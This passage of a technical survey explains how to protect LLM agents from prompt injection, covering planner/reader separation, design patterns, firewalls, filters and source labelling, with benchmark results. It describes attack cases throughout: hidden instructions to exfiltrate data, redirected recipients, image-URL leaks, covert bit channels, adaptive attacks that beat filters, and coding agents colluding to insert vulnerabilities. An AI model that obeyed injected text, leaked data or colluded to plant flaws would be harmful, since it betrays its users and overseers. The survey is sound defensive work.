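The simplest way to apply this to the applicant example is to give one planner all three tools. (Keeping the separate agents would raise the further problem of what they write to one another.) The job then runs like this:

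| Step | What the planner sees | What the reader sees | What the program does |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The user asks for a summary of all applicants to go to Julie on Slack | The request and the tool descriptions | Nothing | Passes on the request |
| The planner calls `query_sql` | A notice that `VAR1` is ready | Nothing | Runs the query and stores the rows as `VAR1` |
| The planner asks for a summary of `VAR1` | A notice that `VAR2` is ready | The instruction to summarise, and every row, with any injected text | Gives the rows to the reader and stores its answer as `VAR2` |
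| The planner calls `send_slack_message` with Julie as recipient and `VAR2` as the message | A notice that the call went through | Nothing | Replaces `VAR2` with the summary and sends it |

### Why injected text cannot add a tool call

Suppose an applicant hides an instruction in his record to email everyone's data to an outside address. Only the reader receives it, and the reader may follow it completely. But the reader has no tools, so it can at most write a request for an email into its answer, which becomes part of the text stored in `VAR2`. The planner has `send_email` throughout the job, but it chooses each step from the user's request, the tool descriptions, its own earlier calls and the program's notices. Nothing the applicant writes changes any of these, so he can't influence whether the planner uses `send_email`.

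This argument does not depend on how persuasive the text is or how well the reader resists it. It also covers the false error message, because file contents that imitate an access error would sit in a variable, and the planner would receive only confirmation that the read had succeeded. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models the pattern in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In that formalization, the planner's steps are fixed in advance, and an injection can make a reader's answer wrong but cannot add a call.

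The argument depends on the planner's context staying free of untrusted text, which is hard to ensure. A user might paste an attacker's text into the request. The tool descriptions might come from an outside server, in which case, as Dongol notes, they are untrusted content too. Or the program might forward the wording of a delivery failure notice when it should report only that the message failed. Willison worried most about mistakes like these, since one new feature that leaks untrusted text to the planner removes the protection. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use.

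He allowed one exception to the rule that the planner never sees the reader's output. If the reader only has to pick from a fixed set of categories, the program can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner.

### What injected text can still change

The pattern protects which calls are made but not what they contain, so the applicant can still slant the summary Julie receives, for example by getting the reader to leave out his rivals.

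Even showing text to the user can leak private data. Willison points out that an image's web address can contain this data, which reaches the attacker's server as soon as the user's software loads the image. A link does the same when the user clicks it. He advises builders to allow links and images only from an approved list of addresses.

The pattern also had a flaw that Willison had missed. Researchers at Google DeepMind described it in their paper on CaMeL, a later system that builds on his. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The planner cannot read the notes, so it asks the reader for both. Text injected into the notes can make the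 reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner then sends the document to the attacker while making only the calls it had planned.

In the applicant example, the recipient is safe because the user named Julie. A builder should therefore check whether each argument of every sensitive call comes from the user or from a reader.

A reader can also leak private data through a reply that the attacker is supposed to get. In one of Dongol's examples, the program gives the reader a user's private notes and an attacker's email and asks it to draft an answer. A proper answer would depend only on the email, but a reader corrupted by injected text quotes the notes, and the planner sends them. The reader can reveal only what the program gives it, so leaving out the notes would have prevented this leak. Some tasks need both private data and untrusted text, and CaMeL handles those by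 labelling each value with its source and checking the labels before a tool call.

### Why two copies of the same model are enough

Developers can trust a model as planner while treating an identical copy as potentially hostile, because an injection affects a model only through the text in its context. It does not alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the surrounding program puts into its input, so two calls with different inputs and different tools are separate even when both use the same weights. Peters-Gill and colleagues used GPT-5.2 in both roles.

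Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how well dividing work between agents blocks injected text without changing the model. They first tested a single gpt-5-mini agent that could both read and send email against 22,899 injected emails that had beaten older models in a public challenge, and 649 worked. They then split the job between two gpt-5-mini agents, one that read the email and could only store a summary, and one that could send email but received only the summary. Two of the 649 attacks still worked. When they used a single agent but made it write its summary in a structured format, 92 of the 649 worked.

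The drop from 649 to 2 probably overstates the benefit. Cheng and Tsao chose those 649 attacks because each had worked once, and some might have failed on a second try even without a defence. The attacks were also written for a single agent, so they weren't designed to survive being summarised. This design also separates the agents less than the dual-model pattern does, because the agent that sends email still reads text written by the other agent. When Cheng and Tsao combined the split with the structured format, none of the attacks worked, but injected content still got into 63.7% of the summaries. Someone who designed an attack for this system could try to reach the sending agent through the summaries, a route that opaque variables would close.

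The planner and the reader can therefore safely use the same model, as long as they don't share a context. If the planner can see the reader's conversation history, or loads memories that the reader has written, injected text can still reach it.

There can be other reasons to use two different models. Extracting a name from an email is easier than planning a job, so the reader can be smaller and cheaper to run. Willison relays a suggestion that it could run on the user's own computer, so that the company hosting the planner would never receive the user's private data. A weaker reader is probably easier to fool, though. This doesn't affect which calls the planner makes, but it matters when someone relies on the reader's output.

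### Six patterns for separating reading from acting

The dual-model pattern is one of six that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, collected and applied to ten kinds of application. All six follow one principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger an action with harmful consequences. (When they write "orchestrator" in describing the dual-model pattern, they mean the ordinary program between the models and not a coordinator.)

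The most restrictive pattern gives the model a fixed menu of actions. The model translates the user's request into one of them and never receives the result. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the page for changing a password. Injected text in the order database cannot affect the model, because the model never reads the database. But a user tricked into pasting in a malicious request could still trigger the wrong action. The builder also has to foresee everything users will want, and gives up much of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

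An agent can do more if it plans its tool calls before it reads untrusted text. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe, commits to reading the calendar and then writing one email to his address. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a tool call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

How well a plan protects the system depends largely on how tightly it specifies each call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose plan fixes only the commands `find` and `mv`, which search for files and move them. Injected text could make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive while still following the plan. A plan should therefore fix the arguments as well as the tools, at least where the user's request determines them.

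When a system must answer the same question about many documents, the builder can give each document its own isolated reader. If the task is to email this month's invoices to the accounts department, each reader opens one file and answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice. Ordinary code, or a model that sees only those answers, then collects the matching files and sends them. An attacker can still get a malicious file included, as with a forged invoice, but that file can't change the answer for any other. Similarly, a job candidate could inflate the score for his own résumé but not lower anyone else's. The pattern is less useful when the answer depends on reading several documents together.

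The dual-model pattern can carry free text from a reader to a tool, so it suits tasks such as summarising emails. It can also limit how much of the final text a reader controls. To compare candidates, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the planner write a template sentence with blanks for a name and a number of years. Readers extract each candidate's years of experience, and a program calculates the difference and fills in the blanks. A reader that has followed an injected instruction can still report too many years, but it cannot change the wording of the template.

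In a further development, the planner writes a complete program before anything reads untrusted data. The program can repeat steps, test conditions and call readers, so it can handle a request to notify all of a user's regular collaborators when their number is unknown. For questions about a database, the program can analyse the rows without any model reading them, but then the model cannot check whether the result answers the question. Where the program does call readers, injected text can still distort what they return. CaMeL is built on this pattern.

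The last pattern removes the user's prompt from the model's context to protect against a user who is hostile or has pasted in hostile text. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds wording meant to extract a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the program deletes the request before the model writes a reply from the results. The customer's wording may have influenced the query, but it can no longer influence the reply directly. Willison (2025), in his own *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, says he is "slightly confused" by this pattern but understands it to be safe if the results cannot contain any text from the original prompt. The results also need to come from a trusted source, since the model reads them.

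| Pattern | What the acting model reads | What injected text can still do | A task it suits |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Fixed menu of actions | The user's request | Pick the wrong action, if it is in the request | Customer service with a few set actions |
| Planning before reading | The request, then results as it carries out the plan | Change anything the plan left open | Sending a schedule to a named person |
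| One reader per document | Short, checked answers | Misrepresent its own document | Sorting invoices or scoring résumés |
| Dual-model split | The request and the names of variables | Change any text or value that a reader returns | Summarising records for a named recipient |
| Writing code before reading | The request | Change what readers return, and choose among the program's branches | Jobs with repeated or conditional steps |
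| Removing the prompt | The results, without the request | Influence the query | A public chatbot that answers from trusted records |

It is sensible to start with the fixed menu and loosen the design only as far as the job requires. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend combining patterns, because no single one is likely to be enough. In the applicant example, the planner could set its steps before anything reads the database, and a separate reader could write a short entry on each applicant. The program would join the entries, and the planner would send them to Julie as one opaque variable. An applicant could still exaggerate his own entry, but he could no longer remove a rival's. Julie would get separate entries instead of a comparison, and the company would pay for one model call per applicant.

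### Can a general-purpose agent be secure?

The six patterns make agents more secure by preventing them from doing some tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees as long as agents and their defences both rely on the current kind of language model, so they advise developers to build agents for particular applications.

Models have become much harder to fool since they wrote that. But Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that even the most robust models they tested still followed injected instructions when facing a strong attacker who adapted to them. This fits the 2025 position, which was about guarantees rather than how often attacks succeed. The existing proofs also apply only to agents that meet certain restrictions. Dongol's framework excludes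 agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no plan made before the reading began to check those calls against.

Companies have released general-purpose agents all the same. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes one that Google built into its browser. Its planning model reads web pages to decide what to do next, which Parker acknowledges makes it inherently vulnerable. Google added a second model, inspired partly by the dual-model pattern, that receives a description of each proposed action but no unfiltered page content, and can veto the action if it doesn't serve the user's goal. This reverses Willison's arrangement, because the exposed model proposes the actions and the isolated one only checks them. The check should catch an action unrelated to the request, but seems less likely to catch a plausible action with one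 manipulated detail, such as the wrong product in a shopping basket. Google combines it with other safeguards and aims to make attacks difficult and costly rather than impossible.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that fixed plans break too easily. An outdated interface or a missing software package can stop the whole job, even without an attacker. They argue that general-purpose agents must be able to replan, and accept that outside information will then influence the plan. Where a model has to judge whether a change of plan is safe, they would show it only narrow, structured information and never the raw text. They also warn that common tests miss the problem. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular test, require an agent to revise its plan or its permissions, so a system with a fixed plan can score well and still fail at everyday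 work.

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) try to keep the separation while letting the agent adapt. One agent reads the untrusted material and sends brief hints to a nearly identical agent that acts. Because an attacker may have influenced those hints, the design's safety depends on their observation that attacks on the newest models tend to need long injections, and an attack short enough to fit in a hint would defeat it.

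## Choosing what the reading model may send back

Instead of the short hints in Hu and colleagues' design, a builder can have the reader return an opaque variable, a value from a fixed set, a structured record with some free text, or a prose summary. The more of the answer the tool-holding model can see, the more kinds of task it can do, but an attacker who controls the reader can also tell it more.

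### How much an attacker can express

Counting the different messages that a format allows gives a rough comparison. The unit is the bit, the information in one answer to a yes/no question. If a program accepts only $K$ different answers from the reader, then, as *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) explains, each answer carries at most

$$\log_2 K \text{ bits}$$

This limit holds even if injected text controls the reader completely, provided that ordinary code checks the answer and rejects anything outside the set. A standard English keyboard has 95 printable characters, so each character of free text can carry about 6.6 bits.

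| What the reader returns | The most it can tell the planner |
| :- | :- |
| An opaque variable | 0 bits |
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 3 bits |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 3.5 bits |
| A record with one text field of 200 characters | About 1,300 bits, plus the other fields |
| A summary of 1,000 characters | About 6,600 bits |

An opaque variable carries zero bits from an attacker to the planner only if nothing the planner sees depends on the variable's contents. If the program also reports to the planner whether the reading model succeeded, an attacker who can make that model fail can send the planner one bit.

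Limiting the reading model to a small set of answers keeps out new instructions because the builder decided in advance what each answer means. An attacker who controls the reading model can choose among eight categories, but he can't tell the planner to "send the file to this address" unless one of them means that. A 200-character free-text answer would have room for that instruction. The protection also depends on who wrote the options. If the program builds its list from product titles or file names that strangers chose, their text reaches the planner along with the choice.

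An answer's size in bits does not measure the harm it can do. A single "yes" could approve a refund or reveal that a patient has a particular diagnosis. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* warns that limiting the set of outputs does not by itself prevent leaks.

### False answers and repeated calls

Suppose the company in the applicant example wants a shortlist, and a reader returns each applicant's years of experience as a whole number from 0 to 50. An applicant can't use that number to make the planner send an email, but he can get the reader to report 50 years when he has two. The program can reject 500 as out of range, but to detect that 50 is false it needs another source, such as an employer's records or a person who checks the shortlist.

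A reader with $K$ possible answers can also send more over repeated calls, for a total of $n \log_2 K$ bits over $n$ calls. For 200 applicants and 51 possible numbers, the total is about 1,130 bits, nearly as much as 200 characters of text. A single applicant's text might influence every number if one reader handles all the records, but it controls only his own number, or 5.7 bits, if each record goes to a separate reader.

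Each time a planner asks the reader about the same page, the page's author can influence another answer. The total number of bits in those answers limits how much the author can send to the planner, but it can overstate the danger, since the planner is unlikely to mistake a column of numbers for a command. If the reader returned one letter per call, however, the letters could form a sentence. A builder can cap the number of calls per document or keep a running total of bits. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes such a budget for data leaving a system. Each destination has an allowance that refills at a set rate, and the program delays or cancels suspicious messages once the allowance runs out. The same accounting would work for answers from a reader.

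### What agents can do with numbers and fixed choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents whose readers could return only numbers, true/false values, choices from a fixed list and opaque variables. Each agent's task depends on untrusted content, so a planner that saw only opaque variables would have had to guess. The designers of FIDES, a system that labels data by source, suggested a similar exception for small values.

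| Agent | What the reader returns | Task success, undefended and defended | Attack success, undefended and defended |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | Meeting times from a list of slots, and a description as an opaque variable | 90%, 91% | 63%, 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | The type of bug, the scale of the fix, and the files and lines involved | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

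The attack success rates of zero follow from the design, since every attack needed the acting agent to read an instruction. The effect on task success is more informative. The first two agents needed only two scores per review and a list of free slots, respectively. The bug-fixing agent's success rate fell by about a third, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of plain-language context in real bug reports. Finding a workable set of fields for that agent also took them considerable testing.

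The shopping agent uses the median score across a product's reviews, so one hostile review has little effect, though someone who writes most of the reviews can still decide the result. The bug-fixing agent is easier to mislead. Jacob and colleagues describe its patches as guaranteed to be safe, but the guarantee covers only injected instructions, and they acknowledge among their limitations that the method does not prevent deception. A false bug report could lead the reading model to classify a working login check as faulty logic and give its line numbers, and the acting agent would then try to change it.

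Any list of numbers the reading model sends back needs a maximum length, because a long list could encode text. A single integer with no upper limit could encode just as much, so every number needs a range as well as a type.

### Records that contain free text

Some tasks need names, addresses or other text that nobody can list in advance. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the reading model, a worker agent, return such text inside a record. Before a tool runs, the main agent declares the fields it wants, such as each colleague's name and email address. The worker then reads the tool's output and fills in the record. The main agent never sees the raw output, and because it declares the fields first, nothing in that output can make it request more.

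Keeping the raw text out also prevents it from influencing later decisions. Wen and colleagues found that, in undefended tasks with four rounds of tool calls, an injection succeeded 60.5% of the time when it arrived in the first round and 5.9% of the time when it arrived in the third.

They acknowledge that text fields can still carry an attacker's words. Their check on the record is also weaker than the term "schema-validated" in the abstract suggests. In their detailed description, the program accepts any object that parses as JSON, a common format for structured data, and the declared fields only guide the worker. A worker that had followed an injection could add a field, or put a paragraph where a name should go. The program should reject undeclared fields, check every type and limit the length of text.

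Wen and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Version | Attack success | Task success without an attack |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| Isolated workers and records only | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| The same, with every tool output cleaned first | 0.18% | 50.85% |
| Full system, which cleans an output only after blocking a worker's action | 0.78% | 64.36% |

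Isolation accounts for most of the protection. Cleaning everything blocked a few more attacks, but it also removed information that the tasks needed. The full system avoids most of that loss by cleaning the text only if another model refuses a worker's tool call. That model checks only calls that could change something.

These low rates are not guarantees. If the main agent reads a text field, its next action can depend on what an attacker put there. When the agent only needs to pass along a name or address, the program can store it as an opaque variable, so that the agent reads only numbers and fixed choices from the record.

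### When the tool-holder reads a summary

A common variant of the dual-model pattern gives the tool-holding model a cleaned summary in plain language. This variant is easy to add to an existing agent because the agent works as before, with a summary in place of each tool result.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, compared this variant with three other defences. In the version tested, the output of every tool goes to a reader, and the tool-holder receives only the reader's summary. Both used the same model in these experiments. The reader is instructed to summarise the facts, ignore any commands, copy only plain data such as file names and numbers, and add a warning if the content looks suspicious.

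The simplest alternative was a security warning in each agent's instructions. A monitor used a small model, GPT-5 Nano, to score each action in isolation and block those that looked malicious. A guardian did the same but could also see the agent's history. The table shows attack success in four settings and the share of coding issues the agents resolved without an attack.

| Defence | Harmful browser request | Malware request | Compromised coding agent | Colluding coding agents | Issues resolved, no attack |
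| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 36% | 11.2% | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Security warning | 7% | 0% | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor | 10% | 0% | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian | 9% | 0% | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Reader's summary | 9% | 8.8% | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The browser tests used Qwen3-235B, the malware tests used GPT-4o and the coding tests used GPT-5.4, so the columns are not comparable. Each coding figure comes from 50 runs, which makes the smaller differences unreliable. No defence measurably reduced collusion, in which two agents each made a harmless-looking change and only the combination created a vulnerability.

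Hagag and colleagues did not include indirect prompt injection in any of these settings, although ORBIT can run such attacks. In the first two settings, the user asks for something harmful. In the coding settings, the agents' own instructions tell them to insert a vulnerability while fixing a bug. Neither kind of harmful instruction arrives in the tool outputs that a reader cleans. The results therefore don't show how well summaries serve their main purpose, which is to protect a tool-holder from text hidden in a web page.

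The reader's summary was the only defence that detectably affected legitimate coding work, lowering the share of issues resolved by about nine percentage points. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to detail lost in the summaries, a loss that occurs whether or not anyone attacks. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of legitimate tasks, but the agents usually found another way to finish.

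Hagag and colleagues cite the patterns collected by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues as the basis for their version. They leave out the essential condition in those patterns that the reading model's output must either stay in a variable whose contents the planner cannot see or pass a check that keeps instructions out, such as a check that it is a number. Only the hidden variable strictly guarantees that untrusted text cannot affect which calls the planner makes.

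If the reader returns a summary, the tool-holder chooses its next call after reading words that depend on the untrusted text. Only an instruction to the reader keeps an attacker's request out of that summary, and the design already assumes that an attacker can control the reader. ORBIT's version guarantees that untrusted content passes through the reader before it reaches the tool-holder, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the reader sends back.

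Summarising can even help an attack, as a weak model's paraphrase did in the OMNI-LEAK experiments. But Cheng and Tsao's split between two agents blocked nearly all of the attacks they tried, so a summary can also make attacks succeed much less often. A builder who uses summaries has to measure how often attacks succeed, because the argument that a planner is safe when it sees only opaque variables doesn't apply.

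### Firewalls between agents

Agents that belong to different organisations have to exchange more than yes-or-no answers. For example, a personal assistant booking a trip needs to discuss dates, prices and hotels with a travel company's agent. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) proposed a filter, called a firewall, for each side of that conversation.

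Their incoming firewall turns the other agent's message into a form with a fixed vocabulary:

1. A language model converts the message into fields such as destination, room type and price per night.
2. An ordinary program removes any field that is not on the approved list and any value of the wrong kind.
3. The program replaces names with labels, so the assistant sees `hotel_3` whatever the hotel calls itself. It restores the real name in the reply.

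An injection may fool the model in the first step, but the program in the second step still rejects anything outside the vocabulary. Sales pressure and invented authority don't get through because the vocabulary has no fields for them. The vocabularies had between 112 and 217 fields, so a message could carry far more bits than a single choice, but an attacker can use those fields only to describe trips, houses or insurance policies.

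The outgoing firewall removes detail from the user's private data before the assistant sees it. A home address might become "the Paris area", and an exact age might become "adult". The model that does this never reads the other agent's messages, so those messages cannot influence it.

The test covered 864 attacks in travel, real estate and insurance. Some tried to extract private information and others to manipulate the assistant, for example into exceeding the user's budget. With GPT-5 in every role, the two firewalls together reduced the success of privacy attacks from 84% to 10% and of manipulation from 60% to 3%. In the travel domain, Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested each firewall separately:

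| Firewalls in use | Privacy attacks | Manipulation |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Outgoing only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Incoming only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The incoming firewall provided nearly all the protection against manipulation, and the small difference between using it alone and using both firewalls is within the margin of error. Each firewall stopped privacy attacks that the other missed. The quality of the assistant's plans stayed about the same or improved in most cases, although Gemini 2.5 Pro covered slightly less of what the user had asked for.

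A false price still passes if it is a plausible number. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that removing the sales talk may make a fraudulent offer harder to spot, because the assistant loses a reason to be suspicious. About three-quarters of the remaining manipulation failures involved steering the user's choices, mostly by offering insurance that was real and relevant but more than the user needed. A builder could check prices against a trusted source, but the assistant would still have to judge what the user wants.

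The approach also works only for subjects whose vocabulary someone can write down. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model derive the fields from examples of harmless conversations. This saves work, but the fields may leave out something a future customer needs. In programming or open-ended research, much more of each message would have to be free text, and replacing all of it with labels would leave the assistant little to work with.

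### Filters around tools

A simpler kind of firewall sits between one agent and its tools and needs no fixed vocabulary. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested two such filters, both language models, in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. The Minimizer strips tool calls of information that the user's task doesn't require. The Sanitizer rewrites the tool's output to remove anything that looks like an injection before passing it to the agent.

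On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer reduced attack success from 57.7% to 0%. Task success without an attack fell from 83% to 74%, though Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that most of the tasks that failed repeatedly did so because of the agent's mistakes, not missing text. The Minimizer alone left attack success at 18%. Adding it to the Sanitizer left attack success at 0% and lowered task success to 58%.

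Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe these results as perfect security, but they also argue that the tests are too easy. Many of the standard attacks use fixed wording that a filter can easily recognise. The scoring is also faulty in some AgentDojo tasks, where the injected text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the task fails even if the agent ignores the attack. Another popular test, Agent Security Bench, forces the attacker's tools into the set the agent is about to use. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success without any defence fell from about 70% to 9%. A filter that scores well on that test may therefore be blocking attacks that work only because the test adds those tools.

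A stronger attack sequence, which included attacks adapted to the Sanitizer, succeeded 30% of the time on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the standard attacks had never worked. PromptArmor, a filter that detects suspected injections and removes them, let 75.5% through. Researchers have repeatedly evaded filters that work by judging content.

Filters can still be worth using because they stop many ordinary attacks with little overhead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker must then deceive both the filter and the agent's own model, which makes attacks harder but does not guarantee that they fail. The Sanitizer needs no retraining and no special program for each task. On two groups of AgentDojo tasks, it took about 40% as long as CaMeL. CaMeL also blocked every standard attack but completed fewer legitimate tasks.

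The safest place for a filter is in front of a reading model whose answers a program already restricts. If an attack gets past the filter, the attacker can corrupt a score or a category. If the filter's output goes straight to the model that can use tools, the same failure could lead to a payment or a deleted file.

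## Labelling data by source and checking it before each tool call

A program can record where each value came from and use that record to decide whether a tool may act on it, whereas a filter relies on how the text looks. In the earlier example about Bob's document, the attacker's address looked like any other, but it came from meeting notes that outsiders could alter. A program that tracked the address's source could have stopped the email.

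In this method, called information-flow control, a program attaches labels to data, carries them through every computation and checks them before sensitive actions. Dorothy Denning set out its standard mathematical form in 1976.

### Integrity and confidentiality labels

An integrity label records whether someone untrusted could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Tracking integrity keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require more trustworthy data, and tracking confidentiality keeps sensitive data from people without permission to see it (*SPA*, 2026).

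A value that a program computes from several sources takes on the restrictions of all of them. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, then for a value $z$ made from $x$ and $y$,

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

Combining values can shorten the list of readers but never lengthen it. A program can't reliably tell which parts of a language model's context influenced its answer, so the safe choice is to give all of the model's output the combined label of its entire context.

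*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic rules to check before a tool call. The integrity rule allows a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the call. The confidentiality rule lets an agent send information by email or chat only if every recipient has permission to read it.

The confidentiality rule alone doesn't stop injected text from triggering a message, but it limits who can learn something from that message. The integrity rule alone would let an agent send data to someone new, but only if untrusted text didn't influence the decision, in which case the user presumably wanted the data sent.

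### Two documents and an email

Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarise a budget, a hiring plan and a supplier's latest email, and to send the summary to Carla. Ben and Carla may also read the budget, and Carla and Dev may also read the hiring plan. The supplier sent the email to both Alice and Carla. A single model does the whole job, so everything it reads enters one context:

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the context afterwards |
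| :- | :- | :- |
| Alice makes her request | Trusted; anyone may read it | Trusted; anyone |
| The agent reads the budget | Trusted; Alice, Ben, Carla | Trusted; Alice, Ben, Carla |
| It reads the hiring plan | Trusted; Alice, Carla, Dev | Trusted; Alice, Carla |
| It reads the email | Untrusted; Alice, Carla, the supplier | Untrusted; Alice, Carla |
| It writes the summary | Untrusted; Alice, Carla | Untrusted; Alice, Carla |

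When the agent tries to send the summary to Carla, the call passes the confidentiality rule because Carla is allowed to read everything in the summary. It fails the integrity rule because text in the email could have caused the call or changed its recipient.

A company can choose a more lenient policy. *Information-flow control*, an article on adding labels to Microsoft's products, includes a sample policy for a messaging tool. The policy allows any message from a trusted context. If the context is untrusted, the policy allows the message when every recipient is allowed to read the content, and otherwise asks the user.

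| Call | Both rules enforced | Microsoft's sample policy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Summary of the two documents to Carla | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summary of the two documents to Ben | Refused, because Ben may not read the hiring plan | Allowed, as Alice's own decision |
| Summary including the email to Carla | Refused, because the email could have influenced the call | Allowed, because Carla may read all of it |
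| Summary including the email to the supplier | Refused on both grounds | Alice has to approve it |

The sample policy is easier to use and still prevents injected text from making the agent send data to anyone new without Alice's approval. However, the supplier's email could still make the agent send Carla a false message.

Enforcing both rules on a single model means that one untrusted email blocks every later action that needs a trusted context. The dual-model pattern avoids this by keeping the email in an opaque variable, so the planner's context remains trusted. A policy can then require the recipient to be trusted but not the message body, so the summary can be sent.

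### CaMeL: a program whose values carry labels

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies labels to the pattern in which a model writes a program before anything reads untrusted data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system that builds on it, a CaMeL run goes as follows:

1. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
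3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers.
4. When the program needs something from free text, such as an address, the interpreter calls the reader and stores the answer as a tagged variable.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted. The email tool's policy can allow the address if it is already on the user's list of known addresses, and otherwise require the user's confirmation.

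Because the plan is a program, the interpreter can track which values went into each result. A reminder whose text comes from the user stays trusted even if the same program has also read an email. If a single model had both the user's text and the email in its context, everything in that context would become untrusted.

CaMeL's policies can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels can't. *SPA* points out that the guarantee then depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that writing and maintaining these policies is a burden, and that people who have to approve too many actions may start approving everything.

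### FIDES: labels in an agent loop

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, designed FIDES for agents that choose each step after seeing the result of the last. FIDES keeps a running label for the planner's context. When a tool returns a result, the program compares each field's label with the context's label. The planner sees any field that would add no new restriction, and the program hides the rest in variables. For example, the planner might see an email's date but not its subject or body.

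Besides passing a hidden value on, the planner can read it directly, but its context then takes on the value's label and the policy may block later calls. It can also query a reader about the value and specify the type of answer to return.

FIDES adds that type to the label, so a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email differently from a sentence. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. A reader answers yes or no, and the planner sees the answer. If it is yes, the reader extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing them. An attacker could cause a false event, but would have only one bit to influence the planner's next step.

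Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without these typed answers. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary single-model agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly. The table shows the percentage of legitimate tasks completed without attacks.

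| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Single model, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Single model, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks provided the security but reduced the number of tasks completed, and hiding data in variables recovered some of that loss. On average, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the single model with checks, but about 34 points lower than that of the single model without them. Travel tasks were an exception to FIDES's lead over the single model with checks, because most travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the single model with checks grew to 16 points.

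No attacks succeeded in Costa and colleagues' tests, but that result depends on labels that a real company couldn't produce so easily. They labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the AgentDojo benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in a trusted field. In one banking task, the user asked for a new password if there was a suspicious transaction. The agent judged this from the transaction amounts, which were labelled trusted, and the policy allowed the change. Outside the benchmark, whoever makes a payment chooses its amount, so an attacker could influence the agent's decision.

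### How information escapes the labels

FIDES tracks data that an agent copies into a message, but not what someone could infer from the agent's choice of calls. If an agent emails a supplier only when the bank balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance even if it contains no figures. Costa and colleagues left this gap deliberately. Closing it completely would mean that, once the agent has read a secret, the system must refuse nearly every call that outsiders can observe.

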